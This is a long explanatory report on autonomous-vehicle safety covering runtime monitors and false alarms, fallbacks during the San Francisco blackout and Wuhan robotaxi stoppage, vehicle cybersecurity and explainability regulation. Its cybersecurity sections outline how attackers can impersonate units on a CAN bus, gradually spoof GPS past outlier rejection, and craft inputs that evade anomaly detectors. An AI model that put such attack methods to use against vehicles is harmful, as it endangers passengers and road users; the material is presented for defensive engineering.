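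Suppose a car steers towards the centre of its lane by correcting half of its estimated sideways offset at each step. The estimate can be wrong by up to 20 cm, and wind can push the car up to 5 cm per step. If the car is at most r cm from the centre now, it will be at most r/2 + 10 + 5 cm away after the next step. Starting from 10 cm, this limit grows to 20, 25 and 27.5 cm and never exceeds 30 cm. With 50 cm to spare on each side, the car stays in its lane. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 60 cm, the limit would approach 70 cm, and the car could leave its lane.

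Ranjbar and colleagues use this method to divide a graphics processor among several networks. They increase the error allowed in one estimate at a time and measure how much the reachable set grows or the safety margin shrinks. They then look for the combination of networks that needs the least computation while keeping the reachable set within the safe region. On their simulated racing car, the estimates that mattered most included sideways position and track width.

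The result depends on the error limits being correct. Engineers can usually bound the error of a working distance sensor, but nobody has a comparable bound for a neural network in unfamiliar conditions. If the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no estimated position for the error limits to apply to. An independent detector, such as the one in Perception Simplex, addresses this problem, which better reachability calculations cannot solve.

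### The cost of false alarms

A monitor in a car that checks 20 images a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them are false alarms, it raises 72 an hour, more than one a minute. Even a 0.1% rate is ambitious, since the runway monitors in tests by Dario and colleagues wrongly flagged about 7% to 15% of uncorrupted images when tested separately. If a real danger occurs once in 100 hours, the car has 7,200 false alarms for each real danger. Braking hard for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it.

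A persistence rule requires several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would reduce them to about one every 14,000 hours. The two extra images take 0.1 seconds, so a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 metres before it reacts. The stopping margin has to include that distance.

But consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause another. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next image, the 72 alarms form about 36 episodes an hour. A quarter of these last for at least three images, so the car still reacts falsely about nine times an hour. Requiring more alarms in a row would reduce this number but add more delay.

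Waiting for repeated alarms can also delay a response to real danger. If the monitor detects a problem in 90% of images, independently each time, it has only a 73% chance of raising alarms on all of the first three. Requiring alarms on any two of the three raises the chance of a response to 97%. If false alarms are also independent, this looser rule would cause a false reaction about every seven hours.

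Hysteresis prevents a vehicle from repeatedly switching back and forth between responses. Suppose a car slows down when its uncertainty score exceeds 0.7 and speeds up when the score falls below 0.7. If the score hovers around that value, the car will repeatedly brake and accelerate. With hysteresis, it slows down at 0.7 but does not speed up until the score falls below 0.5. This keeps the car slow for longer but does not delay the initial response. Raising the upper threshold to 0.8 to avoid false alarms would delay it. If the score is rising by 0.5 a second, the car travels another 3 metres before slowing down 0.2 seconds later.

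A less disruptive response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. A car could ease off the accelerator after one alarm and brake only after three, which would recover some of the distance lost while waiting for the third alarm.

### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time to detect what is ahead. It suits conditions such as rain, where perception is worse but still works. It is less suitable on a motorway, where a slow car can be a hazard, and helps little if the car can no longer track its surroundings at all.

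Stopping may bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, a stable state with less risk than carrying on, depending on where it stops. A hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but reaching it requires working steering and enough perception to change lanes. The faults that make stopping most urgent can therefore keep the car from reaching a good place to stop. Braking as hard as possible also increases the risk of being hit from behind. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises amendments, including text on fallback to a mitigated risk condition and on deceleration limits, that were proposed two weeks before the UN adopted its global rules.

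Handing control to a person takes time. If someone needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, a car at 15 m/s covers 75 metres, more than three times its stopping distance on a dry road. The car has to drive safely by itself until the person takes over, so a handover cannot replace an automatic fallback in an emergency. A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can take over.

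An aeroplane cannot stop at the roadside as a car can. It needs forward speed to stay in the air, so its controls must keep working until it reaches a runway, which may take hours. If a vision-based landing system fails on approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again only if something else can still fly it. After the JetBlue upset, the crew diverted to Tampa using the remaining controls. Some drones can hover or land where they are, but a hovering drone will eventually run out of power. An aircraft's backup must therefore be able to fly and land it, which makes the backup harder to keep simple enough to verify.

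A driverless car that is unsure can also ask remote staff, who can interpret a scene that the software cannot. Asking works best when the car can wait safely and a correct answer will arrive soon. A quick answer can still be wrong, as the remote worker's was about the school bus in Austin. The method also depends on most cars not needing help at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars operated well at first, the company's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Towards evening, as more cars reached dark traffic lights, their requests for confirmation overloaded the remote staff.

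Remote workers can quickly be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question. If each car asks once an hour, only about eight workers are busy at any time. If the traffic lights go out and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the 20 workers can answer only 40 questions a minute. Each car then waits about 20 minutes for every five minutes it drives, so about 800 cars are stationary at any moment. Keeping up would take about 90 workers. Waymo's real figures are unknown because it declined to tell the supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

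According to SFCTA, over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo gave no number at a state hearing in January, but admitted that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA counts at least three, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and others that blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

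People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the support for the cars and the hotline for people trying to move them. It also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blames the backlog of requests.

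Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker might need to move one car before another could follow instructions.

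Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars need not consult remote staff at dark traffic lights, ABC7 News reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This addresses the queue but removes a human check when police may be directing traffic by hand, as they did during the December outage. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals covered this weakness, and Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it is not unusual for officers to direct traffic during an outage.

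More staff or fewer questions would not have prevented every later stoppage. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others blocked streets and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of charge. A remote worker cannot move a car with an empty battery, however quickly they respond. Mayor Lurie asked the state to make companies prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

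### Wuhan and the lost connection

The stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, seems to have had a different cause. Police attributed it to a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reports. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This fits one passenger's account that customer service told him there was a network fault. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its remedies by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

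If the commentary is right, the lost connection was a common-cause failure for the whole fleet, and it could also have cut the cars off from remote help. Stopping left passengers in fast traffic on ring roads and elevated roads, though it might have been reasonable for a single car on a quiet street. GDN Online reports that the doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through.

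A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, addresses this weakness. The commentary explains that, under the draft, a car with an unstable connection or no remote help must be able to control itself sensibly using only its own systems. In Simplex terms, the verified fallback has to be on board, and it needs to do more than brake on a busy road.

Regulators and companies can also apply a fallback to a whole fleet by restricting where it operates. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in areas away from the busiest central roads. Starting November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction closure. Paoletto's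 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department acted because such incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its cars' performance.

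## How is the software kept secure in service?

An attacker can choose when to strike and can hit several targets at once, whereas a worn connector fails at random. Someone who breaks into one of two identical computers can usually break into the other the same way, so the probability calculations for redundant hardware don't apply to attacks. Security engineers instead try to close off the ways into a vehicle and to limit the damage when someone finds one they missed.

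### Ways into a vehicle

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, which run parts such as the brakes and door locks. They exchange messages over shared wiring, often a controller area network (CAN) bus. Kukkala, Bradley and Pasricha (2023) explain in *Security-Aware Design of Time-Critical Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* that traditional networks such as CAN have no built-in security. An attacker who reaches the bus can impersonate another unit, replay genuine messages, or flood the network so that other messages can't get through.

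The 2015 attack on the Jeep Cherokee worked this way. The researchers broke into the car's radio from a distance and used it to put their own messages on the CAN bus. Driverless cars have more points of attack because they also depend on satellite positioning, frequent updates and remote staff. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, has an annex that lists dozens of examples, down to a magnet that misleads a gearbox sensor. The main ones fall into six groups:

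| Point of attack | What an attacker could do | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle network | Send false commands or flood the bus | Message authentication, isolation, intrusion detection |
| Sensors | Alter road signs, or tamper with a sensor | Comparison between different sensors |
| Satellite positioning | Broadcast false signals | Cross-checks with motion sensors, cameras and maps |
| Wireless links | Pose as other vehicles, or exploit a bug in the radio software | Message authentication, isolation, memory-safe code |
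| Update servers | Send out harmful software or block a fix | Signed updates, protected keys |
| Remote operators | Send commands from a hijacked workstation | Access controls, limits enforced on the vehicle |

An attacker could strand a company's cars by knocking out its servers, without breaking into any vehicle. A lost connection reportedly had a similar effect in Wuhan.

### Secure boot and signed updates

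Every defence on the car depends on it running the manufacturer's software. Manufacturers use digital signatures to ensure this. The manufacturer first runs the software through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string of bits. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different string. The manufacturer then uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key should be practically impossible.

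Secure boot checks the software's signatures each time a computer starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. If a check fails, the computer does not run the program. However, secure boot can't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in genuine software that is already running, and a robotaxi that stays on all day goes a long time between checks.

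The car also checks an update's signature before installing it. This doesn't stop an attacker from sending an old update, whose signature is still valid, to bring back a flaw the manufacturer has fixed. Cars can prevent this by rejecting any version number lower than the one they already have. But that rule also blocks a return to the older version when the new one is dangerous, as it was for the Airbus A320s that had to go back to their previous software. A manufacturer can solve this by signing the old software again under a higher version number.

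If an attacker steals the private key, or alters the software before the company signs it, every car will accept the attacker's version. Companies can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures without revealing the key. They can also send each update to a few vehicles first, which limits the harm from a malicious update or an unintentional error like the one in Waymo's school-bus software.

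### Memory-safe code and isolation

Many break-ins start with a bug in software that reads data from outside. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for the name of a phone, and an attacker's phone sends a name 200 bytes long. A program written in C or C++ may write the extra 136 bytes over neighbouring memory, which can let the attacker control what the computer runs next. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check the length and stop the program. The system still needs a fallback for the stopped program, but the attacker has not gained control. Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as obeying a command without checking who sent it.

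Isolating a car's systems from one another limits how far an intruder can get. For example, a gateway between the entertainment system and the brakes can pass the car's speed to the display but block all messages in the other direction. Complete separation is harder in a driverless car, because remote assistance, map changes and updates all need a path from the internet to the driving computer. The gateway then has to distinguish legitimate messages from harmful ones.

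### Checking who sent a message

A control unit can prove where a message came from by attaching a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the tag with the same key and discards the message if the result doesn't match the attached tag. The tag must be short because a classic CAN message has room for only 64 bits of data. *CINNAMON* (2021), a design for the AUTOSAR vehicle software standard, uses 40 bits for the data and 24 for the tag.

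A random guess at a 24-bit tag has a one in 16.8 million chance of being right. An attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need 4.7 hours on average to get one false message accepted. The receiver could notice the stream of bad tags long before then, and the next genuine message would often undo the effect of a single false one.

A recorded message still has a valid tag when it is sent again, so a tag alone does not prevent replays. The sender also has to include a value that changes with each message, such as a counter, so that the receiver can reject a value it has already seen. The CINNAMON prototype does not include such a value, so it would accept a replayed message unless something else blocked it.

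*Security in Automotive Networks* (2017) points out that every unit in a protected exchange needs the same secret key, so an attacker who extracts it from one unit can pose as the others. Giving each car different keys at least stops an attacker from using keys stolen from one car against the whole fleet.

### When security makes a message late

Encryption and authentication take computing time, and a brake command is useless if it arrives too late. Kukkala and colleagues give an example of four control units running 12 time-critical applications. When every message used AES, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys, two units were overloaded and four applications missed their deadlines.

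Their timings show how this can happen. On a processor similar to those in cars, encrypting 16 bytes took 0.35 milliseconds with a 128-bit key and 0.415 with a 256-bit key. Suppose a unit spends 25% of its time on ordinary work and must also encrypt or decrypt ten such blocks every 5 milliseconds. With the longer key, the encryption takes 4.15 milliseconds, or 83% of the time. That brings the total to 108%, so the unit falls further behind each cycle. With the shorter key, the total is 95% and the unit keeps up.

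The public-key methods behind digital signatures are far slower. With a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common type, creating a signature with the private key took 17 milliseconds and checking it with the public key took 60. A car at 45 mph travels about 1.5 metres in the 77 milliseconds needed for both.

SEDAN, a design method that Kukkala and colleagues first published in 2020, therefore uses public-key cryptography only to set up shared keys, which takes about a quarter of a second. It uses AES for the messages. Each message gets a minimum key length that depends on the ASIL of the function it serves. A search procedure then lengthens keys where it can while keeping every unit's workload below 100% and every message on time.

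The team tested SEDAN on systems of 5, 12 and 16 control units, modelled on data from a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro. SEDAN met every deadline and minimum key length. An earlier method missed deadlines when it used 256-bit keys throughout. With 128-bit keys, it fell short of the required length 28 times in the smallest system and 96 times in the largest.

The conflict may be less severe than these figures suggest. The earlier method also waits before releasing its keys, which delays messages regardless of key length. A key below the minimum may still be secure, since Kukkala and colleagues themselves write that AES with 128-bit keys is considered very secure today. A designer who accepted 128-bit keys for every message would face a much smaller trade-off. Dedicated encryption circuits can also reduce the delay.

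SEDAN computes its tags with MD5, a hash function that needs replacing because cryptographers broke it in 2004. MD5 took less than 1% as long as the encryption, so a stronger function should add little delay.

### Detecting an intruder

Authentication does not help once an attacker has taken over a genuine control unit, because that unit has valid keys. Intrusion detection looks for suspicious traffic even when the authentication tags are correct. Some detectors search for the patterns of known attacks. They are quick and raise few false alarms, but they miss new kinds of attack. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything different.

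*INDRA* (2020) takes the second approach with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and that can also be used to flag unfamiliar camera images. Compression works only if the network has learned regularities, such as that all four wheels usually turn at similar speeds. If the measured wheel speeds are 50, 50, 51 and 50 km/h, and the network rebuilds all four as 50, the average error is 0.25 km/h. If an attacker changes the third value to 90, the network might rebuild all four as 60, which raises the average error to 15 km/h. The detector raises an alarm when the error passes a threshold. INDRA examines sequences of messages, so it can also catch values that look normal individually but arrive in an unlikely order.

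Ranjbar and colleagues report that INDRA detected over 80% of many types of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. *Robust and Secure Resource Management for Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kukkala, 2022) presents INDRA and two successors, LATTE and TENET. Ranjbar and colleagues report that TENET missed about a third fewer attacks than INDRA, using a model about a twentieth of the size.

INDRA detected attacks that it had not seen in training, since it was trained only on normal traffic. But the researchers chose those attacks, and a real attacker who knew the model could look for false values that it reconstructs well enough to miss. Even a false-alarm rate below 1% can mean frequent alarms on a busy network, as it does for monitors that check camera images.

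The car also has to respond to an alarm without making things worse. It can ignore suspicious messages from a seat heater, but not from a brake controller. If every alarm makes the car stop, an attacker can stop it by sending suspicious messages.

### False positions

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of where they came from. A nearby transmitter can therefore drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming makes the loss of position obvious, but successful spoofing gives the car a plausible but wrong position.

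The usual defence is to combine GPS with other sensors. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which software can work out how far the car has moved. False radio signals can't change these measurements, but small errors add up over time. Lidar can also locate the car by matching its surroundings to a stored map. A Kalman filter combines these sources by predicting the car's position and correcting the prediction with each measurement. For a single coordinate, the rule is

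new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the typical errors are 10 cm for the prediction and 30 cm for GPS, K is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1. A GPS reading that is wrong by a metre then moves the estimate by 10 cm. If the prediction's typical error grows to 30 cm, K rises to 0.5 and the same reading moves the estimate by 50 cm.

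Many systems also reject measurements far from the predicted position. This protects against a sudden false jump, but small errors in a false GPS signal can gradually pull the estimate away from the true position. The filter then rejects the correct lidar position as an outlier and follows the false GPS signal.

In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that cars are more vulnerable to false GPS readings while accelerating or cruising at high speed. They added false readings to recorded drives at those moments. The error grew large enough to send the car off the road in 82% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in 73.5%, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for an older method that ignored the car's motion. The new attacks took an average of about 17 and 22 seconds, respectively.

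The team also made a real autonomous vehicle hit a kerb. For legal reasons, they fed simulated signals into its software instead of broadcasting them. The vehicle's top speed was 4.5 m/s (10 mph), so the high-speed results come only from recorded and simulated drives. The success rates assume an attacker who can track the car's motion and imitate signals of normal quality, so they don't show how often an attack on a public road would work.

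The software can check its position estimate against lane markings, which false GPS signals can't alter. If the estimate puts the car in the middle of its lane but the camera shows it 90 cm to the left, the software can stop relying on GPS and use the camera to correct the position. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests such a check in a simulator and on public driving data. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues) tests another on recordings from real sensors. These checks need visible markings, and they can't reveal an error along the road, such as an estimate that places the car farther from a junction than it is.

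A skilled attacker can also keep the false track consistent with the car's motion and the road map. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), checks based on position alone may miss such a track. The paper proposes comparing manoeuvres as well, for example by checking whether the satellite track shows a turn that the cameras did not record.

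Several antennas can expose fake satellite signals by measuring the direction each signal comes from, since real satellites are spread across the sky, but many vehicles lack the special hardware this requires. Comparing the positions from two ordinary receivers is less dependable. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can mislead both receivers while keeping the apparent distance between them nearly correct. The average error was about a metre at locations a kilometre from the attack's reference point.

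### What the rules require

Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. To get the certificate, it must show how it identifies risks, tests its defences, watches for attacks and responds to them. These duties continue until the last vehicle of each type is off the road. To get a type approved, it must assess the risks, including every threat in the regulation's annex, and protect the vehicle against them. The approval authority then tests a vehicle to check a sample of the defences. The manufacturer must also report on its monitoring at least once a year.

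The regulation leaves a lot to judgement. For example, it requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't set a number of days. Approval is therefore better evidence that a manufacturer has a working process than that its cars can resist any particular attack.

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes how to assess the risks. Engineers list what needs protecting, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, skill and equipment required. Feasibility plays much the same role as a failure rate in hardware analysis, but it can change suddenly. An attack that once took experts months becomes easy when someone publishes a tool for it, so engineers have to keep revising the assessment.

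UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. It requires manufacturers to keep track of the software in their vehicles, check whether an update affects anything a regulator has approved, and protect updates from tampering. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

These rules have a gap where one company builds the vehicles and another runs the fleet. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises a UK presentation from April 2026 on this problem. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer, so the requirement doesn't cover it. New UN rules let operators shut off automated driving remotely, so an attacker inside an operator's network could send that command to its vehicles. The UK proposed adding this risk to the regulation's annex and having manufacturers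 tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. A vehicle could also limit the danger by choosing a safe place to stop when it receives such a command.

In May 2026, Germany asked what legal basis exists for enforcing a manufacturer's duties after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer closes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car that no longer gets updates keeps any flaws researchers find later.

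### Signatures that have to outlast the car

A private car built in 2027 may still be on the road in 2047, and it will need to recognise genuine updates for all that time. The threats listed in Regulation 155 include short keys that stay in use for too long and algorithms that are about to become obsolete.

Encryption and signatures age differently. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns, in an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Signatures on updates remain trustworthy until someone learns to forge them. An attacker who could then deliver a forged update could get any car still relying on the broken method to install it.

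On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had, while testing unreleased AI models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms in the statement, so the effect on vehicle updates is unknown. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics intended to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

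Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed. Tsai quotes him advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Companies commonly sign software with these two methods, and SEDAN uses elliptic curves to set up its keys. If Prince is right, many vehicles will need new ways to check signatures.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators of national security systems to be able to swap one cryptographic algorithm for another. Carmakers need the same ability. A car can receive a new public key and new signature-checking software through an ordinary update, but only while its old signature method is still secure. After that, the car can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from a forgery, and a mechanic may have to install the new software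 by hand.

The first check in secure boot is the hardest to change, because no update can rewrite the permanent memory that contains it. A manufacturer can therefore build in two unrelated signature methods and require both, so that a forger would have to break both.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. The extra size hardly matters for an update of several hundred megabytes, but a single signature would take up 303 classic CAN messages.

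A newer signature method is not necessarily safe either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack affected no systems in use, but if a carmaker had built HAWK into permanent memory as its only signature method, it might now have to replace the chips.

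## What must the system be able to explain, and to whom?

A valid signature shows which software a vehicle was running, but not why the vehicle braked, swerved or stopped. Engineers, supervisors, accident investigators and injured passengers may all want to know why, but they need different information and have very different amounts of time to use it.

### One emergency stop

Imagine a driverless taxi travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) on a wet evening. Its camera network labels a bin bag in the road as a pedestrian, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in 2.5 seconds. A van hits it from behind, and the taxi's passenger hurts her neck.

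The engineers may have seen the same mistake in testing months earlier. Before release, they need to know what makes the network confuse bags with people, perhaps a shiny surface or an upright shape, and how often this happens in the rain. They have weeks to investigate and can examine thousands of images and the network's internal values. An explanation helps them if it points to a change they can test, such as adding pictures of wet bags to the training data.

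The remote worker who receives the alert has only seconds to respond. Someone who reads four words a second needs five seconds for a 20-word message and 75 seconds for a 300-word report. "Stopped for possible pedestrian, hit from behind, one passenger" is enough for her to call for help and keep the car where it is. She also needs to know how sure the system is that it detected a pedestrian, because someone might be lying in the road. She does not yet need to know that the bag had a shiny surface.

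An investigator has months and needs far more detail. She has to establish when the pedestrian label appeared, whether the lidar detected anything, when the brakes engaged and how closely the van was following. She needs the underlying measurements as well as the company's account, since she may have to check one against the other. The car has to save those measurements at the time of the crash, before anyone knows which will matter.

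The passenger may ask her questions even later, when she seeks compensation. She needs to know in plain language what the car reacted to, whether the company already knew about the weakness, and how to dispute the company's answer. An image highlighting the pixels that influenced the network would probably not help her.

### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes similar distinctions in its concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Under this definition, an accurate explanation is inadequate if it reaches a pilot too late to use.

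The concept paper separates explanations for people using a system in operation from explanations for everyone else. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need a detailed view of the system's inner workings to link inputs to outputs, find the conditions in which a model performs poorly and detect bias in its data. Developers must also provide a way to record and retrieve the operating data investigators will need.

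Pilots and air traffic controllers need to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done. Developers have to match the detail of explanations to these users' expertise and the timing to the urgency of the situation. EASA treats these duties as part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

What users need also depends on how much authority the system has. EASA distinguishes three levels:

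- At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out.
- At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority, either with a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B).

If a landing system highlights the runway on a display, the pilot needs enough information to judge whether the system has found the right runway. If the system also flies the approach at Level 2, the pilot has to decide whether to override it, and an explanation is useful only if it leaves time to do so.

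EASA divides Level 2 according to how the system and the user share tasks. The division is fixed in advance at Level 2A but can change during the flight at Level 2B, so the pilot at Level 2B also needs to know which tasks the system is currently handling. EASA considers communication essential at Level 2B but not at Level 2A.

More authority does not always increase the need for explanations during operation, because at Level 3B there is no user to receive them. The only remaining audiences are engineers, authorities and investigators. The concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 to later guidance, partly because giving a system full authority raises new questions about who is accountable. A driverless taxi watched by remote staff would be closer to Level 3A than to any level the paper covers.

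EASA began turning this guidance into rules on November 10, 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways to meet them. EASA slides mark some objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that how strict the assurance must be depends on the effect on safety as well as on authority.

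The proposed specifications are generic and do not by themselves change the rules for certifying an aircraft. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

EASA presents its proposal as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Three of the Act's articles deal with the needs of different people.

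Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output.

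Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. A stop button would not be enough for a remote worker supervising a driverless taxi if pressing it left the car stopped in a fast lane. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

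Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system for a listed sensitive use to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list includes software that ranks emergency calls.

Most of the machines in earlier examples fall outside Article 86, and the Act reaches many of them only through the laws for their sector:

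| System | How the Act applies | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot that needs outside safety assessment | Directly | Apply | Does not apply |
| AI safety component in road traffic management | Directly | Apply | Does not apply |
| Aircraft landing system | Through aviation law (Article 108) | Regulators must consider them in new rules | Does not apply |
| Driverless car | Through vehicle law (Article 109) | Regulators must consider them in new rules | Does not apply |

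Articles 108 and 109 of the EU AI Act require EU regulators to take the Act's technical requirements into account when they write new rules for AI safety components. These requirements include Article 13 on transparency and Article 14 on human oversight, but not Article 86 on the right to an explanation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, comes under the vehicle law that Article 109 amends. The transparency and oversight duties can therefore become part of vehicle approval when the European Commission revises those rules.

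Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

The injured taxi passenger would have to seek her explanation elsewhere, such as through the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. She may still need an expert to interpret the evidence.

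### What the driving recorder keeps

The UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the system logs the time of events such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the operational design domain and starting a fallback. It also stores continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

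TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that the event log can settle whether a person or the system was driving, and whether a fallback followed the right procedure. An ordinary crash recorder provides less context. The EU regulation on these recorders (EUR-Lex) excludes the vehicle's location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event.

How much an investigator can reconstruct depends on how far back the detailed recording goes. The experts working on the recorder agreed to make visual images mandatory, and a correction they proposed in April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specified a period from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so this period would have covered everything from detection to impact. It would not show dirt building up on a sensor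 over several days, or a queue for remote help that began an hour earlier.

If the van had stopped in time, there might be no detailed recording. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), two associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses, whose recorders have to store data over several months. They prefer triggers tied more closely to crashes. Under such a rule, a driverless lorry that braked hard for a bin bag and hit nothing might log the events but make no detailed recording. Engineers would lose useful evidence of a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. TRL includes near misses and emergency manoeuvres among the events that the recorded data should help people understand.

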